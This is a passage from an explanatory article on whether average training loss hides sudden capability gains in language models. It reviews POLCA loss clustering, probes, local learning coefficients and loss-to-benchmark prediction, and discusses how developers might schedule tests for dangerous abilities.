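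| Loss changes credited to 50 single weights | 0.792 | 1.9% |
| Squared slope along the POLCA directions | 0.664 | 28.4% |
| POLCA without the curvature correction | 0.948 | 30.7% |
| POLCA | 0.973 | 35.5% |
| POLCA with random directions | 0.902 | 3.1% |
| POLCA with the checkpoints in shuffled order | 0.856 | 30.4% |

The comparison between 0.973 and 0.514 gives POLCA an advantage. Clustering ordinary loss gave two clusters, while POLCA gave up to three for each direction in the published graphs, with up to 50 directions. The maximum of many values tends to be higher than the maximum of two. Kangaslahti and colleagues also tuned the clustering settings on this task, and chose high-curvature directions over several alternatives because those directions worked best on it. Testing the same settings on a new task would be fairer.

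Fifty random directions in a space of 9.5 million dimensions capture, on average, about 0.0005% of the squared length of a movement. They still produced a cluster with a purity of 0.902, higher than the 0.856 for high-curvature directions from shuffled checkpoints. A nearly pure cluster is therefore poor evidence that its direction is specially related to carrying.

Removing tokens may explain some of the high purity. Suppose a model can add two digits but can't yet tell whether to carry, so it splits its probability between two answers. A movement that favours the higher answer lowers the loss on sums with a carry and raises it on sums without one. Removing the tokens whose loss rises would leave mostly carries, even though the model had become no better at telling the two cases apart. Random directions could produce the same effect.

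This would also explain why ordinary loss curves don't separate the two kinds of sum. Working out that there is no carry takes the same skill as working out that there is one, so the model should improve on both kinds together when it learns that skill. Reporting each group's purity before the removals and also tracking the removed tokens would help test this explanation.

Each of the two main tests used a single trained model, so it is also unclear how much the result depends on the training run. In *Convergent Evolution* (2026), transformers trained on three-digit addition with the AdamW optimizer had accuracy on new sums that jumped after 1.5 to 2 billion tokens with one random seed but stayed at chance with another. That task represented each whole number as one token, which differs from predicting digits one at a time, but the finding is still a reason to repeat the POLCA test with more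 seeds.

### What counts as a hidden breakthrough

Random directions gave hidden breakthroughs in 3.1% of clusters, compared with 35.5% for the high-curvature directions. This is better evidence that these directions matter, but the counts depend on a loose definition of a hidden breakthrough. Kangaslahti and colleagues apply the break statistic to each token in a cluster, and it returns a time even for a curve with no jump. They count the cluster as having a hidden breakthrough if the average of these times is later than step 1,000.

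The definition sets no minimum size or sharpness for the change. If every curve in a cluster were flat apart from noise, the times of their sharpest bends would be scattered over the run and average about 5,000, so the cluster would count. A cluster would also count if 80% of its tokens had their sharpest bend at step 300 and the rest at step 5,000, since the average would be 1,240. Because the statistic marks where a falling curve levels off, a drop that began before step 1,000 could also count as a late one.

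These problems don't explain why ordinary loss and random directions give so few hidden breakthroughs. Their curves probably bend most sharply early in training, when the loss falls fastest. By contrast, about 45 of the 50 POLCA directions come from checkpoints after step 1,000. If a token's slope along a direction tends to be largest around when that direction has high curvature, the method will tend to produce late bends.

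The squared slopes support this explanation. They contain no information about how far the weights moved or whether the loss fell, yet 28.4% of their clusters had a late breakthrough. Kangaslahti and colleagues suspect that most of the effect comes from how they choose the directions. The 35.5% is therefore not an estimate of how many skills the model learned suddenly after step 1,000.

A useful control would be to run POLCA on a model known to learn gradually, such as one of the linear models in which each part of the error shrinks exponentially. If POLCA reported many hidden breakthroughs there, they would be artifacts of the method.

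### Grammatical groups in Wikipedia text

An earlier workshop version of the method, *Loss in the Crowd* (2024), covered only arithmetic. Natural text is a harder test because nobody has a complete list of the skills it requires. Progress on natural text may also be more gradual. *Convergent Evolution* found that representations of numbers developed smoothly from the start of language-model training.

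For the English test, Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a three-layer model with 40 million weights on 115 million tokens of Wikipedia. They measured the loss on 12,600 validation tokens every 200 steps. They discarded 4 of the 30 directions because the average loss rose along them.

To label a cluster, the researchers used a program that assigns parts of speech to each token and the three tokens before it. At each of these four positions, they found the smallest set of parts of speech that covered at least 70% of the cluster. A label counted as simple if it needed no more than two parts of speech. Of the 26 remaining directions, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple label. The researchers then read the ten examples closest to each cluster's centre and refined the labels by hand.

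Some groups are easy to recognise, such as "of", commas after a parenthetical phrase, and the later parts of foreign names. One direction separated appositive noun phrases, which rename a noun just mentioned, from similar phrases that don't, such as items in a list. When the projected loss of one cluster fell, the other's rose, although the falls were generally larger than the rises. The formula predicts this opposite movement when the weights move along a direction on which two groups of tokens have opposite slopes.

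Similar clusters recur across the 22 directions, so the directions don't represent 22 separate skills. Repeated line breaks, for example, form a cluster along at least three of them. Some clusters consist of padding, the filler added to bring short passages up to a standard length. A cluster can also have a simple label without showing a sudden change. The figure of 22 counts grammatical patterns, and Kangaslahti and colleagues give no percentage of hidden breakthroughs for English.

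Some of the handmade labels are imprecise. The text describes one cluster as "to" and "from" after a sentence's first clause, but the figure describes it as "from" and "the". Independent labellers who hadn't seen the curves could check whether people agree on the descriptions, and labelling random groups of tokens would show how often a simple label fits by chance. The method probably also misses meaningful groups, because parts of speech can't describe many of the things a model learns, such as facts or the topic of a passage.

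Clustering the ordinary loss curves gave only two groups, padding and the continuation of nouns split into several tokens, both with breakthroughs very early in training. Some POLCA clusters had later jumps in projected loss while their ordinary loss stayed smooth. But the ordinary loss curves show the average over all tokens in a cluster for English and the median for arithmetic. These curves could look smooth even if each token's loss dropped suddenly, because the drops could come at different times. The graphs therefore don't show that any single token had a jump hidden inside a smooth curve.

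Some of the changes are also small. For the direction that separated the noun phrases, the axis for projected loss is marked only down to −0.1 nats, while the axis for ordinary loss goes up to 10. A fall of 0.1 nats raises the probability of the correct token by about 11%. A single change of that size would be a modest breakthrough, though many of them could matter together.

### Is a jump along one direction a new ability?

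If a token's own loss stays smooth, the model's ability to predict that token has changed smoothly, even if its projected losses jump. A jump along one direction could still reflect a sudden change in how the model makes the prediction, but it also depends on how the researcher divides the space of weights.

Both jumps in the invented token's projected losses disappear if directions A and B are replaced with C, which points halfway between them, and D, which is at right angles to C. The weights, the token and its loss stay the same. Because the weights always move equally along A and B, all of their movement is along C and none is along D. The projected loss along C therefore falls by exactly 0.6 nats in every interval, and the projected loss along D stays at zero.

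A researcher needs a reason to prefer A and B to C and D before treating the jumps along A and B as two learned skills. High curvature is one possible reason, but Kangaslahti and colleagues acknowledge that a high-curvature direction could mix several concepts, and they regard the best choice of directions as an open question. Directions that aren't at right angles might match concepts better, but their contributions would no longer simply add up to the change in loss.

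It would be more convincing to intervene on the model. Researchers could take the model just after a jump, undo only its movement along the relevant direction, and test it on new sums. If it became worse at deciding when to carry but could still add digits that need no carry, that would show the direction is connected to the skill. They could also check tokens that depend mainly on that skill, where the ordinary loss should drop at the same time. The published POLCA experiments include neither test.

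*When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of standard to the vectors inside seven language models. At eight checkpoints of each model, the researchers split the vectors into components, kept some of them, and put the simplified vectors back into the model. When they chose components that reproduced the original vectors accurately, they typically kept the equivalent of 73% of the available components. When they instead chose components that preserved the model's predictions, they kept 6.6%, and accuracy fell by 0.8 percentage points.

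The simplified vectors in the second case reproduced almost none of the variation in the original vectors. A model's predictions therefore don't necessarily depend on the largest patterns inside it, and the same may be true of the weight directions with the highest curvature. Bernas and colleagues studied vectors rather than movements of the weights, so their experiment is a reason to test POLCA directions by intervention, but it doesn't test them.

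*Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) gives stronger evidence for a different kind of hidden change. Models learned internal features that carried out intermediate steps of a task before the task loss fell at all. Removing individual features harmed performance, so the models were relying on them. POLCA could miss such features as they form, because it divides up changes in loss and these features don't yet lower the loss on their own.

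As of December 2026, no published study appears to have repeated the POLCA experiments or applied the method to a larger model. The main obstacles are the amount of computation needed to calculate curvature for billions of weights and the need for closely spaced checkpoints. To reduce the computation, Kangaslahti and colleagues suggest using directions that are easier to compute, since these reduced the purity of the carry clusters only slightly. But random directions, which take the least computation, missed nearly all of the late breakthroughs that the method was designed to find.

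## Which capability changes can the average loss miss, and what else can be measured?

The average loss can miss a new ability because the ability affects very few tokens, or because the model has learned some of the necessary steps but can't yet use them to improve its predictions. Averaging over a smaller, well-chosen group of tokens reveals abilities that affect few tokens, but researchers can find partly learned ones only by looking inside the model.

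### A skill that affects one token in 100,000

Suppose a model learns a skill that lowers the loss by 3 nats on one token in every 100,000, which makes the correct token about 20 times as probable in those cases. The average loss falls by 0.00003 nats.

Suppose also that the developer scores the same 10 million tokens at every checkpoint, and that each token's loss fluctuates independently by about 0.5 nats between checkpoints. The standard error of the average, meaning its typical random error, is then 0.5/√10,000,000, or about 0.00016 nats, which is five times the size of the change. On the 100 affected tokens alone, the mean falls by 3 nats with a standard error of only 0.05 nats.

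The developer is unlikely to know exactly which 100 tokens to watch, but a rough guess can be enough. If a group of *G* tokens contains *m* affected ones, each affected token drops by Δ, and the fluctuation is *s*, then

fall in the group's mean / standard error = *m*Δ / (*s*√*G*)

| Tokens in the group | Affected tokens | Fall in the mean (nats) | Standard error | Fall ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
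| 10,000,000 | 100 | 0.00003 | 0.00016 | 0.2 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.03 | 0.005 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.3 | 0.016 | 19 |
| 100 | 100 | 3 | 0.05 | 60 |

The drop is clear even in a group where only 1% of the tokens depend on the skill. A developer could notice when a model learns to name chemical compounds by measuring its loss on 10,000 tokens of chemistry text, without working out which ones are names.

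Enlarging the validation set to 2.5 billion tokens would reduce the standard error to a third of the drop, but ordinary training progress would still hide the drop in the average loss. Under the formula that Kaplan and colleagues fitted, the average loss falls by the same amount, 0.00003 nats, about every nine steps around step 30,000.

Another option is to search all 10 million tokens for large drops without first guessing which tokens a skill affects. In this example, a threshold of 2.5 nats would catch about 84 of the 100 affected tokens and, if the fluctuations were normally distributed, only about three others. But if the skill lowered each loss by just 1 nat, a threshold of 1 nat would catch about 50 affected tokens and nearly 230,000 unaffected ones, even though the mean loss of the 100 affected tokens would still fall by 20 standard errors. In a real run, many tokens also drop for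 unrelated reasons, so the search would return a mixture of skills that someone would have to separate.

### What the average loss predicts well

The average loss nonetheless predicts many test scores well. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* compares models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights, all trained on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested on 12 benchmarks about every 43 billion tokens of training. The scores for all three sizes fell on the same curves when plotted against average training loss.

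On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved steadily from the start, and the rank correlation between loss and score was between −0.95 and −1.00, where −1 means that every fall in loss goes with a rise in score. These correlations are weak evidence by themselves, since loss and scores would both improve during training even if they were only loosely connected. The overlap between model sizes is much better evidence. Another 28 models, trained separately on 33 to 500 billion tokens, largely followed the same curves.

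The other four benchmarks were two sets of exam questions and two of mathematical word problems. On all four, every model performed at chance until its loss reached about 2.2 nats, and then began to improve. The researchers found this threshold only by testing the models, because nothing about the value itself sets it apart. The average loss can therefore indicate when a model will gain an ability if someone has already measured the threshold on a similar model, but it can't be used to predict an ability that nobody has seen before. The threshold also can't be applied directly to a model with a different vocabulary or different training text, because that model's losses are on a different scale.

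Later work confirmed how much the training text matters. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) found that the training data determined how a model's loss on one dataset relates to its loss on other datasets and on test tasks, while model size, tokenizer and even major differences in architecture had little effect. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "perplexity-capability correspondence" for the general pattern that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities. The paper assumes this correspondence, without testing it, to draw conclusions from models with as few as 4 million weights.

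Forecasting a score is harder than matching one. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that reported good forecasts. They counted a task as predictable if its scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Only 18 tasks (39%) met this standard. As the loss fell, scores on the other tasks got worse, rose and then fell, jumped, fluctuated too much, or showed no trend.

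This is consistent with the earlier finding that models with the same loss get the same scores. If every model scored at chance at losses above 2.2 nats and improved below that, the loss would determine the score exactly, but nobody could have forecast the improvement using only models above that loss.

The relationship between loss and capability also depends on the validation text. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama, on a test where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short description. When they measured loss on C4 text, both groups of models followed the same curve of test score against loss. When they measured it on computer code, the models trained on C4 seemed much better than RedPajama models with the same loss. On a test of conversational question answering, switching the validation text reversed which collection looked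 better.

Small details of the test can have a similar effect. In two studies that used the same training dataset, scores on one commonsense test rose and fell irregularly in the first study but followed a clear trend in the second. The studies differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

The average loss predicts a model's mean score across benchmarks better than its score on a single benchmark. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared eight ways of training a model with 150 million weights. All seven alternatives to the standard method beat its mean accuracy of 41.0% on five benchmarks, but the model with the lowest loss did not have the highest accuracy. At this scale, a difference of 0.05 nats in loss corresponded to only 1 or 2 percentage points of accuracy, and scores on single benchmarks varied too much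 to rank the methods. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, found that reductions in loss came with better benchmark scores even when the reductions came from repeating or paraphrasing old text.

### Models that learn better than their loss suggests

Developers usually fine-tune a model before releasing it, which means training it further on examples of the behaviour they want. This follows pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict text. Loss is a less consistent guide to quality during fine-tuning. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), the rank correlation between validation loss and judged quality on customers' tasks ranged from −0.88 to −0.38, depending on the model and method. At −0.38, loss accounts for about 14% of the variation in quality rank.

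Pretraining loss can also favour the wrong model to fine-tune. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, pretrained models with different amounts of weight decay, the setting that pulls weights towards zero. They then fine-tuned the models on six reasoning tasks and compared the weight decay that gave the lowest pretraining loss with the one that gave the best results on those tasks:

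| Model | Training tokens per weight | Best weight decay for pretraining loss | Best weight decay after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion weights | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In four of the five cases, the model with the lowest loss was not the one that learned best afterwards. Han and colleagues tried only a few values in each case, so the best value may lie between them, but the direction was consistent. The loss measures how well a model already predicts its pretraining text, which is different from how readily it can learn something else.

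### Learning before any loss falls

In the detection example, the affected tokens had large loss drops that a better choice of tokens would reveal. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* describes a case where choosing tokens better doesn't help, because the loss on the task itself stays nearly flat while the model learns the intermediate steps.

The researchers trained more than 18,000 small transformers on ten tasks, such as adding binary numbers or finding the order in which to visit the points of a network. On six of them, the lowest loss the models could reach barely improved over a wide range of computing budgets, then fell rapidly as the budget grew further. The loss within single training runs followed the same pattern.

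They used linear probes to look inside the models during the flat stretch. A linear probe is a simple formula that predicts one fact from a model's internal vector, such as whether the next column of a sum receives a carry. They trained a separate probe for each layer and position on 10,000 examples. As a baseline, they trained the same probes on models with random weights, because even an untrained network preserves some information about its input.

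The probes could read several intermediate results, including the carry in binary addition, before the loss began to fall. Each digit of the sum is the parity of the two input digits and the carry. As in the parity task, a model that can't yet combine all three bits can only guess, even if it has worked out the carry.

They then removed each feature to see whether the models needed it. If a probe reads a feature from a vector x by calculating w·x + b, they replaced x with the closest vector that leaves the probe undecided:

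x\* = x − [(w·x + b) / |w|²] w

This table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with removing a random direction:

| Task | Carry removed | Next digit of the first number removed |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, 16 bits | −41.2 | 0.0 |
| Addition, 32 bits | −50.4 | −92.7 |
| Addition, 64 bits | −75.1 | −6.4 |
| Multiplication, 16 bits | −20.3 | −0.05 |

Removing the carry hurt performance every time, but the effect of removing the next digit ranged from nothing to almost total failure. A probe can find information that the model doesn't use or also stores elsewhere. As with removing heads from a finished model, these removals show only what a successful model relies on, not what the features did during the flat stretch.

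After the loss dropped, many of the features again became harder for probes to read, possibly because the models began to represent them differently. A weaker probe reading therefore doesn't necessarily mean a model has lost an ability.

The researchers knew which features to look for because each task has a standard algorithm with known intermediate steps. Most language skills have no such algorithm, and it is unclear whether learning from ordinary text has similar quiet periods.

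### Measuring complexity with the local learning coefficient

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues looked for hidden changes without first deciding what the model might be learning. At each checkpoint they estimated the local learning coefficient (LLC), a measure of how complex the model is around its current weights.

The definition starts at a low point of the loss. Take all nearby settings of the weights whose loss is within a small amount ε of that low point, and let V(ε) be the volume they fill. As ε shrinks, the volume shrinks roughly as

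V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

and the exponent λ is the LLC. (The full formula also has a logarithmic factor.) A single weight *w* shows what the exponent counts:

- If the loss rises as *w*², the weight can move by √ε in either direction, so it adds 1/2 to λ.
- If the loss rises as *w*⁴, the weight can move by the fourth root of ε, so it adds 1/4.
- If the weight has no effect on the loss, its range doesn't shrink at all, so it adds nothing.

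The LLC is therefore a little like half the number of weights the model really uses. It doesn't measure the valley's curvature, which POLCA uses to choose its directions. If the loss rises as 100*w*² instead of *w*², the permitted range of *w* is ten times narrower, but it still shrinks in proportion to √ε, so λ is still 1/2.

Nobody can calculate this volume for a real network. Instead, Hoogland and colleagues started from each checkpoint and took many small random steps, using the slope of the loss and a pull towards the starting point to keep the weights nearby. They then estimated

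λ ≈ *n*β × (average loss during the walk − loss at the checkpoint)

where *n* is the number of data samples and β controls how strongly the loss restrains the walk. If most changes to the weights damage the model's predictions, the loss rises a lot during the walk and the estimate is high.

### Two stages within one bump

Their language model had two layers, no MLP layers and about 3 million weights. They placed a boundary between stages wherever the LLC curve briefly levelled off, and then looked for changes in the model's behaviour and attention heads within each stage:

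| Training steps | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learns which tokens tend to follow the current one |
| 900–6,500 | It learns common sequences of three or four tokens and begins to use information about position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads start to form |
| 8,500–17,000 | Previous-token heads keep developing, induction heads form, and the in-context learning score improves |
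| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

Olsson and colleagues found a single bump in the average loss when induction heads formed. Measuring the LLC reveals two stages in the formation of the same circuit, with previous-token heads appearing first. The LLC fell during the first stage, as if the model were getting simpler while it built half of the circuit. Hoogland and colleagues think interactions between heads may have caused the drop, but they don't have a full explanation.

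Other measurements showed that before either stage, between steps 900 and 6,500, the heads that later formed the circuit had already begun to write to and read from the same part of the model's internal vectors. Their attention patterns and the model's predictions had not yet changed measurably.

A second model is a clearer example of a capability change that an average would hide. It had about 50,000 weights and learned to infer a linear relationship from examples in its context. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, its average loss on typical inputs fell steadily, but it got worse at handling unusually large inputs. The LLC fell markedly during this period, and many weights in the final normalization layer went to zero.

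These stages are less firmly established than they may appear in the table. The theory defines the LLC only at a local minimum of the loss, and a model in the middle of training usually isn't at one. Hoogland and colleagues also found the boundaries first and then looked for matching changes. So much changes early in training that a similar search might find something in almost any interval. Repeating the search with randomly placed boundaries would help test this. Other random seeds gave similar stages, so the boundaries are unlikely to be just noise.

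The method also takes a lot of computation. Estimating the LLC at every checkpoint of the 3-million-weight model took around 200 hours on a graphics processor. A version with fewer random walks took about two hours per run on one of Google's AI chips, which is still a lot for such a small model.

### Following separate attention heads

A single number for the whole model can't show which part has changed. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) therefore let the random walk change the weights of just one attention head at a time, which gave a separate curve for each of the 16 heads in the same type of two-layer model.

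A standard clustering algorithm sorted the curves by shape, and the groups matched the heads' functions. For example, previous-token heads and induction heads fell into different groups. In the second layer, heads that followed a simple rule, such as copying or matching brackets, tended to have lower coefficients than heads that had memorised many common token sequences.

Measuring the loss on a different kind of text showed what particular heads were for. Two induction heads had nearly the same coefficient on general text, but one had a much higher coefficient on code. When Wang, Hoogland and colleagues removed that head, the predictions that worsened most tended to involve punctuation and special characters.

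An average loss curve does not show when a head changes function, as one first-layer head did during training. At step 8,500, it helped predict one set of common sequences. By the end of training, it mainly helped with closing brackets and quotation marks, apparently by passing information to a second-layer head.

The exact values of the estimates can't be checked, because nobody knows the true coefficient for a transformer's heads. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues are more confident in the ranking, in which a higher estimate means a more complex head.

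### Choosing what to measure

Each method requires knowing something about what to look for, having access to the model's internals, or waiting until the run is over.

| Method | What it needs | What it can catch | What it tends to miss | Usable during training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | A fixed validation set | Changes that affect many tokens | Rare skills and unfinished ones | Yes |
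| Loss on fixed token groups | A guess about the relevant text | Rare skills of an expected kind | Skills nobody expected | Yes |
| Clustered loss curves | Per-token losses from many checkpoints | Groups of tokens that improve together | Separate skills behind one token | Mostly afterwards |
| LLC for a model or head | Access to the weights and a lot of computation | Internal changes with little effect on the loss | Small changes, and what a change means | Values yes, stages and clusters afterwards |
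| Probes | Internal vectors and labelled examples | Known steps towards an ability | Steps nobody thought to look for | Yes |
| Capability tests | Tasks with known answers | The ability itself | Abilities the tests don't cover or bring out | Yes |

Tracking the loss on fixed groups of tokens probably gives the most useful information for the effort. Computing the average loss already requires computing every token's loss, so the developer only has to save the values. For 10 million tokens and 150 checkpoints, this takes about 3 gigabytes at two bytes per value. If the model later turns out to have a surprising ability, researchers can choose a relevant group of these tokens and trace its loss back through the run.

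*SuperValid* (2026) makes the choice of groups more systematic. It builds a separate validation set for each subject area and fits an S-shaped curve that converts the loss on that set into a predicted score on related benchmarks. The curve's lower limit is the score from guessing. When a model is near that limit, its loss on the subject can fall noticeably before its score moves, so the loss could give an early warning. But the curve must first be fitted to other models, some of which must already score above chance.

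Clustering is better suited to finding skills that nobody expected. It works best after training, because a curve's shape isn't clear until the loss has dropped and levelled off. The same is true of POLCA's projected losses and of stage boundaries in the LLC, since a researcher needs later checkpoints to tell a plateau from a brief pause. If clustering reveals an unexpected group of tokens, the developer can follow that group from the start of the next run.

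Capability tests are the most direct method, but a small test can miss the start of an improvement. If a model guesses on 1,000 questions with four options each, its expected score is 25% with a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so a real gain of 2 points could easily go unnoticed. Recording the log-probability of each correct answer as well as the score would often reveal progress sooner.

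### Deciding when to test for dangerous abilities

A smooth loss curve is not evidence that a model has gained no dangerous abilities. This matters for safety policies that require a developer to act before a model reaches a certain capability level. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's safety policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. A later version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model without stronger safeguards if its capabilities were far enough below the relevant thresholds. Both rules are about capabilities, so no loss value can satisfy them. At most, the loss can help a developer decide when to test a model's capabilities.

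The average loss would be a poor guide for scheduling tests for dangerous abilities. Suppose a developer ran these tests each time the average loss fell by another 0.1 nats. Under Kaplan and colleagues' formula for a model of fixed size, less than 0.1 nats of improvement remains after about step 44,000, so after a test at that step, the rule would never trigger another, however long training continued.

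Scheduling tests by compute avoids that problem but can leave long gaps. Some measures of "effective compute" also account for better algorithms, so a more efficient run counts as larger. If a developer ran tests each time effective compute quadrupled, an ability that appeared just after one test could go unnoticed until the next. By then, nearly three quarters of the training so far would have happened after the ability appeared.

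Frequent measurements on token groups could help fill these gaps. For example, a developer worried about cyberattacks could measure the loss on a fixed collection of security-related code at every checkpoint, and run the full tests early if that loss dropped unexpectedly. The developer would still have to run the full tests on a regular schedule, because the collection might not include the tokens that matter.

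Developers should also be careful about applying loss thresholds from earlier models to new ones. If one model became able to answer certain biology questions at a loss of 2.2 nats, a successor trained on different text might do so at a higher or lower loss. Removing hazardous documents from the training data can shift the threshold in the same way. Pretraining loss is also an imperfect guide to how well a model will learn from later training, so it makes sense to test both the original model and versions fine-tuned on the relevant task.

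### Abilities gained after pretraining

The pretraining curve ends before reinforcement learning, an increasingly important source of new abilities. During this stage, a model produces its own answers, and training makes it more likely to give the kinds that earn a reward, such as correct solutions to math problems. Developers can still measure the model's loss on ordinary text, but there is no particular reason to expect it to fall as the model gets better at solving problems.

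Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on an index of many benchmarks began rising almost twice as fast around April 2024. This roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with a growing emphasis on reinforcement learning. The timing is a good reason to keep testing after pretraining ends, though it doesn't prove that reinforcement learning caused the acceleration.

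The usual progress curve for reinforcement learning plots the average reward over many problems, so it has the same weakness as the average loss. If the success rate on one problem in 1,000 jumps from 0% to 60%, the overall success rate rises by only 0.06 percentage points. To see the jump, a developer would have to keep a fixed set of problems and record the success rate on each one.
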